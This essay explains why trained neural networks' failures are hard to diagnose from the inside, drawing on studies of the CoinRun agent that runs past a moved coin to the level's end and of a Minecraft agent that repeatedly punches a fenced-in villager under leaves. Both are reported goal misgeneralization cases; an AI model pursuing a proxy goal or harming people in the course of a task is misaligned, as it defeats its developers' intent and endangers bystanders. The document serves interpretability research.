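# Why it is hard to explain from the inside why a trained neural network fails, even a small one

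## What would count as explaining a failure?

Interpretability research tries to establish what a trained neural network has learned and how it computes its outputs. One of its most obvious uses is diagnosis. When a network makes a mistake, its developers would like to look inside and find the cause.

In the video game CoinRun, the player runs and jumps past saws, enemies and lava to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, and then moved the coin. The agents still crossed the new levels skillfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end.

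Someone who asks why an agent trained on a coin game skips coins may want to know which levels cause the mistake, what happens inside the network between the pixels and the chosen move, or how the training could have produced such an agent. Each question needs different evidence.

### How a game-playing network learns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards rather than examples of the right move. The agent acts, the environment returns a new observation and sometimes a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that rewarded behavior becomes more frequent. In CoinRun, the only reward is 10 points for getting the coin.

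The agent is a neural network, and it can be quite small. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists every layer of the network it studies. The network receives one 64-by-64-pixel frame of the game and has no memory of earlier frames. The frame passes through five convolutional layers. Each layer slides a set of small learned detectors across its input, and each detector produces a channel, which is a grid of numbers (activations) showing how strongly the detector responded at each position. The first layer has 16 channels and the others have 32, and pooling layers in between shrink the grids. Three dense layers, in which every unit is connected to the whole of the previous layer, then reduce everything to ten numbers. If the convolutions preserve the size of the grids, the network has roughly 360,000 weights.

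Nine of the ten outputs form the policy, or actor, which gives a probability for each of the nine possible actions. The game picks the next action at random according to those probabilities. The tenth output is the value function, or critic, an estimate of the reward still to come:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here s is the current state, E is the average over what may happen next, the r's are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Both studies set γ to 0.999, so a coin 200 steps away counts for about 82 percent as much as a coin within reach.

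Both groups trained their networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The agent plays a few hundred steps in many copies of the game at once, and the algorithm then compares the result of each action with what the critic predicted. It makes actions that went better than predicted more probable and those that went worse less probable, and it moves the critic's estimates toward the rewards the agent received. PPO keeps each update small and repeats the cycle. Langosco and colleagues ran it for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, which took about 30 hours of GPU time per agent.

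Reward depends only on what the agent does in the levels it plays. If "go to the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every training level, the reward does not favor either one, which researchers call underspecification. The critic helps train the policy but does not choose the actions, and the two can learn different things. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable and found that the critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, yet the agent ran straight through all 114 times it got there. So a correct account of the critic may explain little about why the agent moved as it did.

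### Incompetence and the wrong goal

The agent that skips the coin still plays competently. Its failure is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent on unfamiliar inputs but pursues something other than the intended goal. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent no longer acts competently: it gets stuck, or jumps onto a saw.

Langosco and colleagues turned this distinction into a calculation. For the path τ that a policy follows in the new environment, they compute two probabilities. The first, p_agt(τ), is how probable the path would be if the policy were pursuing a goal, averaged over all the candidate goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is how probable it would be if the policy were a lookup table from observations to moves, averaged over all such tables. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is, on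 average, larger than p_dev(τ). The group tested the definition on scripted paths in a small grid. It gave paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route a probability of 0.07. The calculation requires a sensible list of candidate goals, and the group concedes that it quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

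The definition also uses only behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a more recent definition that does the same: the policy behaves "as if in pursuit of the proxy goal". A proxy goal is one that calls for much the same behavior as the intended goal during training. Saying that an agent has misgeneralized its goal therefore classifies the failure but leaves open whether anything inside the network represents "the right-hand end" as a goal.

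### What the tools measure

Four kinds of tool recur in attempts to look inside.

Attribution divides an output among the things that contributed to it. The crudest version takes the gradient, that is, how much the output would change if a given pixel or activation changed slightly. Hilton and colleagues used a more careful method, integrated gradients, on a hidden layer. Write A(x) for the layer's activations on frame x and F for the rest of the network, so that the value estimate is F(A(x)). The method scales the activations up gradually from zero to their real values, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the activations:

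attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

The symbol ⊙ means that each activation is multiplied by its own average gradient. The resulting shares add up to F(A(x)) − F(0), the whole difference between this frame's estimate and the baseline. They break down only one output on one frame, and even that breakdown can be hard to interpret. In the simpler gradient maps that Langosco and colleagues made, saws sometimes appeared to raise the value estimate, so the group used the size of the attributions and ignored their sign.

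A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a network's activations. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) used one on a language model that operates websites and often tries to click on things that are not on the page. The probe could distinguish these errors from valid actions before the model had written a word, with an AUC of 0.80 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). This result shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore treat an ordinary probe as correlational evidence in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

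Ablation goes further because it changes the network. Researchers remove a component, for instance by setting its activations to zero, and observe how the behavior changes. Barez and colleagues score the component's necessity as 1 minus the ratio of performance after the ablation to performance before it. They define sufficiency by the opposite experiment, which keeps the component intact and replaces everything outside it.

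Activation patching swaps activations between two runs. Suppose two frames are identical except for a coin, and the agent jumps in one and runs on in the other. A researcher can copy a channel's activations from the "jump" frame into the "run" frame. If the agent now jumps, the channel was sufficient to restore the jump. If copying in the other direction makes the jump disappear, the channel was necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the two directions are not symmetric, and that a researcher must keep track of which one an experiment has tested.

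Patching and ablation can seem to contradict each other because they measure different quantities. Suppose two components each add 0.5 to the margin in favor of jumping, for a total of 1. Deleting either one leaves a margin of 0.5, so jumping still wins and both components look dispensable. But replacing one of them with its activation from another run, where it contributed −1, lowers the margin to −0.5. The decision flips, and the same component looks decisive. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealized model, that there are cases where patching any single component flips the decision and ablating any single component leaves it unchanged. Both results are correct, so "this part is responsible" is ambiguous until somebody says which quantity they mean.

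### Three answers to "why did it fail?"

Explaining a failure could mean identifying which inputs trigger it (a behavioral explanation), which internal computation produces it (a mechanistic explanation), or why training led to that computation (a training-based explanation).

We can have any one of these without the other two, as with an agent that Hilton and colleagues damaged on purpose. They had found a direction in one layer's activations that seemed to detect saws, and they edited the next layer's weights so that it no longer used that direction. The original agent died on a saw in 0.37 percent of levels and the edited agent in 12.76 percent, while the rate of other failures hardly changed.

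Suppose three people receive the edited agent and know nothing of its past. The first runs it on a few thousand levels and learns that saws kill it, which gives her the behavioral answer without looking at the weights. The second compares its weights with the original's and sees which connection is missing. He has found the faulty computation, but he cannot say which levels are dangerous until he works out what that connection responded to. The third reads the laboratory notes and learns that the agent trained normally and that someone cut a connection afterward. The others could not have learned this from the play records or the weights. An agent trained only on levels without saws might fail in much the same way with quite different weights, and someone who knew about its training levels could expect trouble before seeing it play or inspecting its weights.

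We have fairly good behavioral and training-based answers for the coin-skipping agent. It fails when the coin is away from the end of the level, and it was trained only on levels where the coin was at the end. The mechanistic answer does not follow from either of these, or from methods that trace a behavior to particular training examples. As Barez and colleagues point out, those methods attribute behavior to the training data and leave out the internal computation.

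A mechanistic explanation may not be worth the effort for the coin agent, since placing some coins elsewhere during training reduces the problem. The argument for it rests on cases where nobody knows the trigger in advance. Two networks can behave identically on every test but compute their outputs in very different ways, one by a rule that also works on other inputs and one by a shortcut that fails on them. Tests can find failures, but they can't rule out failures on inputs nobody tried.

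### Five tests for a mechanistic explanation

Researchers do not all mean the same thing by "explain". Aghzal and colleagues use the word both for understanding a model's internals and for being able to use that understanding to improve the model. Hilton and colleagues want explanations that are faithful to the model and, as far as possible, leave out no essential feature. Barez and colleagues count the lack of standard evaluation among the field's persistent problems.

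The five tests below draw on demands like these. They are a yardstick for the cases in the following sections, and the field has not adopted them as a standard. A researcher who has explained a failure mechanistically should be able to do the following:

1. Locate the computation. This means pointing to the weights, channels or directions where the wrong action takes shape, and showing that the action changes when one intervenes there.
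2. Predict new failures, by saying in advance which untried inputs will go wrong and which will not.
3. Repair the failure by changing that computation, while the rest of the agent's behavior stays as it was.
4. Exclude rival explanations that fit the same observations.
5. Account for the successes too, by showing why the same network gets other inputs right.

An explanation can pass one test and fail another, as happened with the website-operating model. Aghzal and colleagues pushed its activations along the direction their probe had found, which corrected 85 percent of the errors but spoiled 7 percent of the valid actions. A minor change in how the prompt listed the available actions removed much of the effect, and the group calls the explanation partial. When an intervention depends this much on the prompt's format, the direction it uses is more likely to accompany the error than to be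 its general cause.

The exclusion test needs an experiment for which the rival explanations predict different results. The permeable wall is an example, though it tests only behavior. "The agent runs right" and "the agent runs to the wall" predict the same behavior on every ordinary level, and their predictions differ only when the agent can pass through the wall. A mechanistic explanation needs experiments of this kind on the network's internals.

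The requirement about successes is easy to overlook. Hilton and colleagues' agent fails on about 1 level in 200, and they often trace the failures to its lack of memory. When a passing enemy hides a saw, the agent moves as if the saw were gone. Lack of memory is surely part of the explanation, but the agent also lacks memory on the levels where it succeeds. An adequate explanation needs the rest of their account too, including where the saw was, when it came back into view and, in many failures, an unlucky random draw from the policy.

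Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions of their own for judging interpretability work in general. Two of these, whether attributions match the effects of real interventions and whether the identified parts are necessary, sufficient and specific, cover much the same ground as location and repair. The third, completeness, is how much of the behavior the identified parts account for, which is close to the demand about successes. The fourth is human interpretability, measured partly by the probability that people fix an error with the explanation minus the probability that they fix it without. The fifth, stability, includes whether a finding survives a change of random seed. The five tests leave this out because they concern one failing network at a time, but it is essential for generalizing from that network to others.

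### Why small agents ought to be easy

There is a good argument that small game-playing agents should pass all five tests without much trouble. Researchers can read every weight, record every activation on every frame, and overwrite any of them. They can train another agent in a day or two, or quickly run an edited one through 10,000 levels. Because they control the game, they can also build two frames that differ only in a single coin, as activation patching requires.

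Researchers can open up some language models in the same way, and they have found circuits in them even though these networks are much bigger. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, and the connections between them, that carries out a recognizable computation. One well-known circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, in this case "Mary". If people can find circuits in a model far larger than a CoinRun agent, the reasoning goes, they should be able to find whatever makes the agent run to the right and watch it form during training. Hilton and colleagues saw a "fighting chance" of understanding even very large networks clearly and thoroughly.

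Neel Nanda, a researcher who works mainly on language models, discusses these agents in *200 COP in MI*, part of a series of "concrete open problems" in interpretability that began in December 2022. He agrees that the same techniques should work, since the agents are neural networks like any other, but he expects reinforcement learning to be harder. Whether an action is a good idea depends on what the agent will do next, so which actions are good changes during training. He guesses that this leaves "vestigial organs" in the network, parts that were useful early on but no longer are. He also doubts that smaller models are always simpler. In his experience, small language models were easier to interpret than large ones, but small image models were harder. He says he is not a specialist in reinforcement learning, and these are hunches more than findings. His list of open problems includes using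 interpretability tools to predict the CoinRun agent's misgeneralization.

The comparison with language models also has a weakness. According to Aghzal and colleagues, most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. The sentence-completing circuit describes how a model correctly completes one type of sentence, which the researchers chose because it isolates a single skill. Barez and colleagues report that even then, a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behavior. That may be enough to understand a skill, but a failure that occurs on 1 level in 200 could fall entirely within the variation that the circuit doesn't account for.

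## What can the tools show in a small game-playing network?

In 2020, Hilton and colleagues made the strongest case for the tools by analyzing the CoinRun agent described above. They identified objects the network had learned to detect, traced several of its mistakes frame by frame, and confirmed part of their account by editing the weights.

They had designed the network with this in mind. They cut a standard architecture from 12 convolutional layers to 5, and they think this helped more than any other change, because the detectors for game objects ended up together in one layer. They left out memory so that they would never have to visualize several frames at once. A single frame normally can't show movement, but this version of the game paints two small squares in the corner of the screen, and their shades of gray indicate how fast the agent is moving horizontally and vertically. The group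 trained the agent for about 2 billion steps, ten times as long as Langosco and colleagues trained theirs.

### From a frame to a labeled feature

The analysis starts with the critic. Since the coin is the only reward in CoinRun, the critic's value estimate is essentially the probability that the agent will finish the level, slightly discounted for time. The group wanted to know which objects on the screen raised or lowered this estimate.

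For this they applied integrated gradients, the attribution method described earlier, to the third convolutional layer, and approximated the integral by averaging the gradient at ten evenly spaced points. This gives one number for each channel at each position in the grid. A positive number means the activation raised the value estimate ("good news" for the agent), and a negative number means the activation lowered it. If the convolutions preserve the size of the grid, there are about 33,000 numbers for a single frame, too many for a person to read.

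Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) reduces them to a handful. The group computed attributions for a few thousand frames and arranged them in a table X, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each of the 32 channels. NMF looks for two smaller tables, with no negative entries, whose product comes close to the original:

X ≈ S · D

Each row of D is a direction, meaning a weighted mixture of channels, and S records how strongly each direction is present at each position. Attributions can be negative, so the group put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. Most directions consisted almost entirely of one channel, so in practice NMF picked out the few channels that mattered most to the critic. The group also tried running NMF on the activations themselves, but a channel may respond strongly to something that doesn't affect the output.

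A direction found this way is still only a list of weights. To learn what it responded to, the group found the frames and positions where the response was strongest and examined those patches of the screen. If the patches showed coins, they labeled the direction a coin detector. They then gave each direction a color and laid the colors over recordings of the agent's play, so a viewer could step through a level and see what was raising or lowering the estimate.

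The labels are less reliable than they look, because the strongest responses are by definition unusual and a direction may do something else most of the time. One direction, which the group labeled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", seems to respond often to platforms without saws, although all of its top examples contain saws. The coin direction also responded to one of the speed squares in the corner when the agent was running right at full speed. The group found this second response only after searching for the strongest response at each screen position separately.

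### Reading the agent's mistakes

Hilton and colleagues used their interface to examine some of the agent's rare failures and report that they could usually understand what had happened. The hidden saw described earlier was one case. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. In a third, the platform it was going to land on dropped below the edge of the screen, and the agent didn't move far enough right to reach it.

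These explanations are believable, but the group chose the cases by hand, and a viewer who knew that the network had no memory could have explained the first and third in much the same way from the video alone. One could test the memory explanation by training a version of the agent with memory and counting how many of these deaths disappear, but the study reports no such test.

The interface added more when the error was in the critic. To find such errors, the group searched for moments when events went much better or worse than the critic had predicted. The measure they used, generalized advantage estimation, adds up the critic's surprises from a given step onward and gives later ones less weight:

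Gₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Each δ is the critic's prediction at the next step minus its prediction at the current step, plus any reward received in between. The group set λ to 0.95.

At one of these moments, the value estimate rose from 95 to 98 percent and then fell back. The attributions showed the coin detector responding to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that happened to be next to a wall. At another, the estimate fell from 94 to 85 percent because the saw detector responded to the agent itself, which was gray-blue in that level and crouching against a mottled background. Nobody could have learned either cause from the recording of the game alone. But both errors lasted one step and neither affected the agent's behavior, so these findings explain wrong estimates rather than a failed level.

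The second case also exposed a weakness in the method. On that frame, most of the directions had large positive and large negative attributions at once, and a good part of the total attribution fell outside the directions that NMF had found. The group had no good explanation, though they suspected that features were interacting in more complicated ways than usual. They also pointed out that NMF gives every frame the same weight, so rare frames hardly affect which directions it finds. This makes failures harder to diagnose, because an agent that succeeds on 199 levels out of 200 is likely to fail on unusual frames, where the attributions are hardest to trust.

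### Breaking the agent on purpose

Up to this point the evidence consisted of pictures and stories that fit them. The editing experiment, which produced the saw-blind agent described earlier, put a number on it. If v is the direction labeled as a saw detector, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes whatever part of the activations lies along v and leaves the rest alone. Hilton and colleagues multiplied the next layer's weights by P. Because v was close to a single channel, the edit came to roughly the same thing as setting about 800 weights to zero. They made a second edited agent in the same way, using the direction for enemies moving left, and ran each agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that each one failed, by the object that it hit.

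| Agent | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Saw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible saws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit increased the failures that the label predicted and left most of the others unchanged. The rise in collisions with right-moving enemies in the third row is probably not an exception, since enemies can turn around.

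For the last row, the group made the saws invisible to the unedited agent, which then died on them in 32.20 percent of levels. The edit therefore produced only about 39 percent of the deaths that complete blindness to saws would have added. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50 percent before the agent's other abilities began to decline. The interface had evidently missed some of the network's ways of detecting saws.

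Adding a fault is also weaker evidence than repairing one. Someone who cuts a car's brake line learns what the line does, but not why a different car failed to stop last week. The original agent died on saws in 37 of its 10,000 levels, and the edit did nothing to explain or fix those failures. Repairing them would have required finding which computation went wrong on those levels and what it should have produced instead. A repair is also harder to get by luck, because most arbitrary changes to a trained network make it worse. The experiment is still worth taking seriously, because making the agent worse in only one respect is some achievement. But the paper lists as an open question whether editing can improve a model "rather than merely degrading" it.

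### One readable layer

Almost everything above comes from the third of the five convolutional layers. The group found interpretable features much harder to find in the others. The earlier layers seemed to be mostly memorized combinations of colors, and the later ones mixtures of objects that the group could not decipher. This makes the network's decisions hard to explain, because the third layer detects a saw at a certain position, but the decision to jump over it has to form in later layers.

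Gradient-based feature visualization, a standard alternative, also failed. This method starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step until they activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. On networks that classify photographs, it often produces recognizable textures and parts of objects. On the CoinRun network, it produced featureless clouds of color in every layer but the first. The group tried shifting the image between steps, penalizing extreme colors, using other objectives, adding noise to the training images and retraining the agent on randomly drawn game characters, but none of these changes made a noticeable difference.

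They suspect that the game is the cause. CoinRun contains few visual patterns, so a network can recognize a coin from a small arrangement of pixels without learning what coins generally look like. This shortcut works on frames from the game, but the network's response to other images is unpredictable. Feature visualization searches among all possible images, so it can run into these unpredictable responses.

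Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, had similar trouble with larger convolutional networks. He trained them to predict the reward in CoinRun from two successive frames, rather than to play the game. On test data, their squared error was about 0.04, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average. He then optimized images to make the predicted reward as high as possible. This produced blotches of pink and yellow in the first frame that turned cyan in the second. For one pair of frames, the network predicted a reward of 724, though the game's maximum is 10. When he edited real frames so that the agent jumped up and reached a coin above its head, one network predicted an average reward of only 0.15. Filan could show that the networks had not learned the game's reward, but he could not say what they were computing instead.

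### Does variety in training make a network readable?

Hilton and colleagues noticed that their readable layer works at the same level of description as the game's randomness. CoinRun changes the positions of coins, saws and platforms from one game level to the next, but it draws them with the same few images and always applies the same rules. According to their diversity hypothesis, a network will usually develop readable features for one level of description, such as objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. They argue for "only if" on the grounds that a network trained on little variety can memorize its training data and doesn't need features that work in general. They defend "if" more loosely, saying they expect it to hold very often.

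To test it, they trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, two agents for each size. Two researchers then judged how many of the main features in each agent made sense, without being told how many levels it had trained on. They asked whether a feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate was reasonable. The table shows the average results.

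| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

The agents trained on 100 levels completed more than 99.9 percent of those levels, the best training result of all, so their training scores showed no sign of a problem. But the features of one such agent focused on irrelevant background objects, and its value estimate rose so smoothly that the agent appeared to have memorized how many steps remained.

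The trend is steep, but the measurements are rough. For one of the 100-level agents, one researcher rated 53 percent of the features interpretable and the other rated 9 percent. The group acknowledges that the judgments were subjective and that a rater could sometimes guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the value estimate. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which can make a trend look cleaner than it is. They call the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven". When they retrained with randomly drawn characters, the added visual variety did not make feature visualization work, which is some evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis. They suggest that variety may have to be judged by what the task requires, because an agent can ignore variety that doesn't affect its score.

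Later work supports "only if" better than it supports "if", though none of the studies below repeats the CoinRun experiment. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, studied a toy network that squeezes lists of 10,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero, into as few as two activations and then tries to restore them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the input, W and b are learned, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. Each of the 10,000 entries in x represents a feature. After training on a large dataset, the network with two activations stored five of the features as the corners of a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. When it was trained on a small dataset, the features showed no apparent pattern, but the training examples formed a regular polygon. The network had memorized examples and learned no general features. In a commentary published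 with the article, the researcher Adam Jermyn reports that general features appeared once the data contained each feature about ten times, although the pattern was less clear in networks with more activations.

This is the mechanism that Hilton and colleagues had guessed at, but in a network that plays no game and takes no actions. It also shows that whether a network seems interpretable depends on what one looks for. The small-data networks had a clear structure made of stored examples, but someone looking only for features would have called them unreadable.

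The evidence for the "if" half of the hypothesis is less encouraging. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people images that strongly or weakly activated a unit in an image classifier, then had them guess which of two new images would activate it more. They collected over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. Networks trained on 400 million images were no easier to interpret than networks trained on about 1 million. The hypothesis could still hold, because a million photographs may already contain all the variety that helps, and the ratings for CoinRun also stopped rising after 30,000 levels. But the result gives no reason to expect that more data will make the remaining features interpretable. The study does support the CoinRun group's decision to label features from real examples, because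 real images helped people more than synthesized ones on every network where Zimmermann and colleagues compared the two.

A closer comparison comes from *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town. The agent plays Heist, a maze game in which it collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opens the matching locks and reaches a gem. Its network follows the reduced five-layer design of Hilton and colleagues, and it trained on an unlimited supply of random mazes. The first layer contained some separate detectors for the keys and the gem, but in two deeper layers the same channels responded to all four objects, and only the strength of the response differed. When the experimenter swapped the object at the end of an otherwise identical maze, the channels' activations over time kept nearly the same shape, with average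 correlations of 0.93 and 0.96.

Sparse autoencoders did not separate the objects either. Researchers use these additional networks to pull apart channels that mix several things, by re-expressing a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. The result is an imperfect counterexample, because a channel whose strength indicates the object is still readable once somebody has worked out the code, and because the order of the keys never varied in training. But a researcher who looked for one channel per object in those layers would have been misled, even though the mazes were random.

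### A Minecraft agent that attacks villagers

Video PreTraining (VPT) is an agent that plays the building game Minecraft. It has 250 million parameters, about 700 times as many as the CoinRun network. It is a useful second case because researchers who studied its internals found a striking failure. VPT was trained on 70,000 hours of recorded human play and then with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe. Each frame passes through convolutional layers and then a transformer, the architecture behind language models. The transformer's 64 attention heads draw on the last 128 frames, a little over six seconds of play.

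Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretability in Action* that VPT sometimes beats villagers to death. They found this by testing a guess, not by inspecting the network. They knew that vision models often rely on incidental cues, so they looked for something the agent might mistake for a tree, and tried villagers in brown clothes standing under leaves. In ordinary villages the agent sometimes attacked these villagers, but they ran away and it stopped attacking. The group then fenced a villager in with invisible blocks and put leaves and logs above his head. In about 30 percent of episodes the agent punched him until he died, which takes around 20 punches.

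Jucys and colleagues think the agent mistakes the villager for a tree trunk, and two observations support this. VPT normally opens its inventory after chopping a tree, and in one recording it opened an empty inventory after attacking the villager. The group also visualized the fifth convolutional layer and saw no clear boundary between the villager and the tree. But a simpler rule, such as "hit whatever stands under leaves", would also fit these observations. Gradient maps suggest that from a distance the network responds more to a tree's foliage than to its trunk. Testing the agent with a stone column under the leaves, or a villager in other colors, would help to decide between the two explanations. Jucys and colleagues classify the case as goal misgeneralization, but whether that label is right depends on the mechanism, which nobody has yet identified. If the agent does mistake the villager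 for a trunk, one could equally say that its goal is intact and its recognition of trees is at fault.

The group also tested causes inside the network. They recorded an episode of 300 frames in which the agent ran to the villager, punched him for a few seconds and then looked up to chop the logs. For every frame, they set each of the 8,192 outputs of the attention heads to zero, one at a time, and recomputed the agent's action probabilities. Removing a single output made a meaningful difference only where the agent was undecided, not where its probability of attacking was close to 0 or 100 percent. A logarithmic scale, which would reveal small changes near those extremes, showed almost the same pattern. So the experiment could not identify any output responsible for the confident punches, the behavior that needed explaining. The cause may be spread over many outputs, or it may lie in the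 convolutional layers, which the experiment did not test.

The group worked with recorded frames because live play was too variable and too slow. VPT draws its actions at random from its probabilities, and one episode takes about 15 minutes of processor time. In an early trial, the group gave the agent the logs it needs for a crafting table, and it picked them up, dropped them and went looking for trees. The group had to run more than 500 more episodes to see it do this again. At that rate, finding out whether an edit has changed a rare behavior can take hundreds or thousands of episodes.

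A cruder intervention had a strong effect. The group took the network's activations in front of a tree, subtracted those in an empty field, and added three times the difference during play. The agent then punched the air with no tree nearby, but it could no longer do tasks it had managed before. When the group subtracted the difference instead, the agent stood in front of a tree and did not punch it. This difference in activations can therefore drive the attack action, but the experiment doesn't show that the same signal is at work when the agent faces a villager.

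Jucys and colleagues came closest to a repair with a rule applied to the network's output. VPT is usually more than 99.99 percent certain when it attacks a tree in front of it, so they blocked every attack with a probability below 99 percent. In a preliminary trial, the agent left the villager alone, chopped a real tree and made a wooden pickaxe. It then got stuck trying to dig down through the grass, apparently because its attack probability never reached 99 percent there, and could not complete its task. The rule also did not change whatever in the network causes the agent to attack a villager under leaves.

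## Why did a coin detector not reveal that the agent would skip the coin?

On ordinary CoinRun levels, Hilton and colleagues' display picked out coins and showed that they raised the critic's value estimate. A reader could easily have expected the agent to go for the coin. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) ran the same published network on levels where the coin had been moved. Unless the agent bumped into the coin by accident, it ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end of the level.

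### What the agent does when the coin moves

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed CoinRun to test whether agents can cope with levels they have never played. In every level, the character starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right. This layout doesn't undermine that test, but it means an agent can collect every coin without distinguishing "get the coin" from "get to the end".

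The coin-skipping experiment first appeared in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) by Koch, Langosco and colleagues, who revised and retitled the paper the following year. They moved the coin only to places the agent could reach. When the agent failed, they recorded whether it had died or got stuck, or had instead reached the end of the level without the coin, which it often did.

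It is hard to tell how often the agent ignores the coin, because an agent that runs to the right hits many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them, compared with 55.50 percent for a script that ignored the screen and switched at random between running right, jumping right and pressing down and right. With so many levels, the gap of 3.63 points is far too large to be chance, but it may not show that the agent is attracted to coins. The trained agent also dodges enemies and lava, so it survives to run into more coins, and Armstrong and colleagues think this could plausibly explain the whole gap. They also warn that their score differs a good deal from the one in the 2022 paper, which used a different baseline.

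A better comparison is with an agent that can play the game but can't see the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than such an agent did, so the coin seems to have had some influence on it. But when Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the coin invisible to agents they had trained themselves, the average reward stayed nearly the same. Both results may be right, because the two groups used different architectures and training algorithms, and one measured average reward while the other measured the share of levels in which the agent ran past the coin.

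The replication by Shah and colleagues also shows that the failure doesn't depend on a lack of memory or a shortage of training levels. Their network had a memory, and it could draw on almost 100 million levels instead of 100,000. On average over ten random seeds, the agents still ran to the end and typically ignored the coin.

The agent's tendency to skip the coin depends on whether the coin is ever placed away from the end of the level during training. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed at random 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of the time, and the agents ran past it less often as the percentage rose. adamShimi, commenting on jbkjr and Langosco's post, read their graph as showing that 2 percent was enough to cut these failures to about a third. He also noticed that the agents died or got stuck more often. He guessed that a few randomly placed coins teach the network that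 running right is not enough, without making it competent at anything better. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly within the last 20 percent of the level was enough for their agents to find coins anywhere.

### Two cues that always appear together

Hilton and colleagues had nearly described the problem a year earlier, in a remark about attributions with an unexpected sign. Every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could produce that rise by adding 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or by adding 3 for the coin and subtracting 1 for the wall.

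To see what follows when the two cues separate, let c be 1 when a coin is in view and 0 otherwise, let w be the same for the wall, and write the change in the estimate as

ΔV = a·c + b·w

If the coin and the wall always appear together, ΔV can only be 0 or a + b. The squared error that training reduces is then (a + b − 2)² on every frame that shows the end of the level, and it is zero for any weights a and b that add up to 2. Training on more levels of the same kind would not determine a and b separately, because each level gives the same equation.

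The first two rows of this table are Hilton and colleagues' example, and the last two extend it.

| Rule | Coin and wall together | Coin alone | Wall alone | Coin's attribution on a training frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for coin, +1 for wall | +2 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +3 for coin, −1 for wall | +2 | +3 | −1 | +3 |
| 0 for coin, +2 for wall | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| +2 only if both are present | +2 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

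All four rules fit the training levels perfectly, but for a coin standing alone they predict anything from 0 to 3 points. The training data can't be used to tell which rule the network learned. Its weights implement one rule or another, though, so one might hope to identify it with attribution.

This works for the first three rules. Integrated gradients, the attribution method behind the display, returns exactly the points each cue contributes, and someone who saw +3 next to the coin could correctly predict +3 for a coin on its own.

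The method can't distinguish the fourth rule, ΔV = 2·c·w, from the first. It scales both cues up from zero together, and at a fraction α of their full strength, the gradient with respect to the coin is 2α. This averages to 1, so the coin gets +1, and so does the wall by the same reasoning. The first rule produces the same attributions, but under the fourth, a coin alone adds nothing. The calculation is correct, but it only divides up the estimate on a frame that has both cues, which doesn't determine what the network will do with one of them. Nobody has shown that a CoinRun critic follows the fourth rule, but it is a simple way that a coin detector could matter on every training level and become irrelevant when the coin moves.

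If the data fit the rules equally well, accidents of training can determine which one the network learns. In the additive version, the error depends only on the sum of a and b, so gradient descent changes both by the same amount at every step and the difference between them stays the same. Weights that begin at 0 and 0 end at +1 and +1, while weights that begin at −1 and +1 end at 0 and +2.

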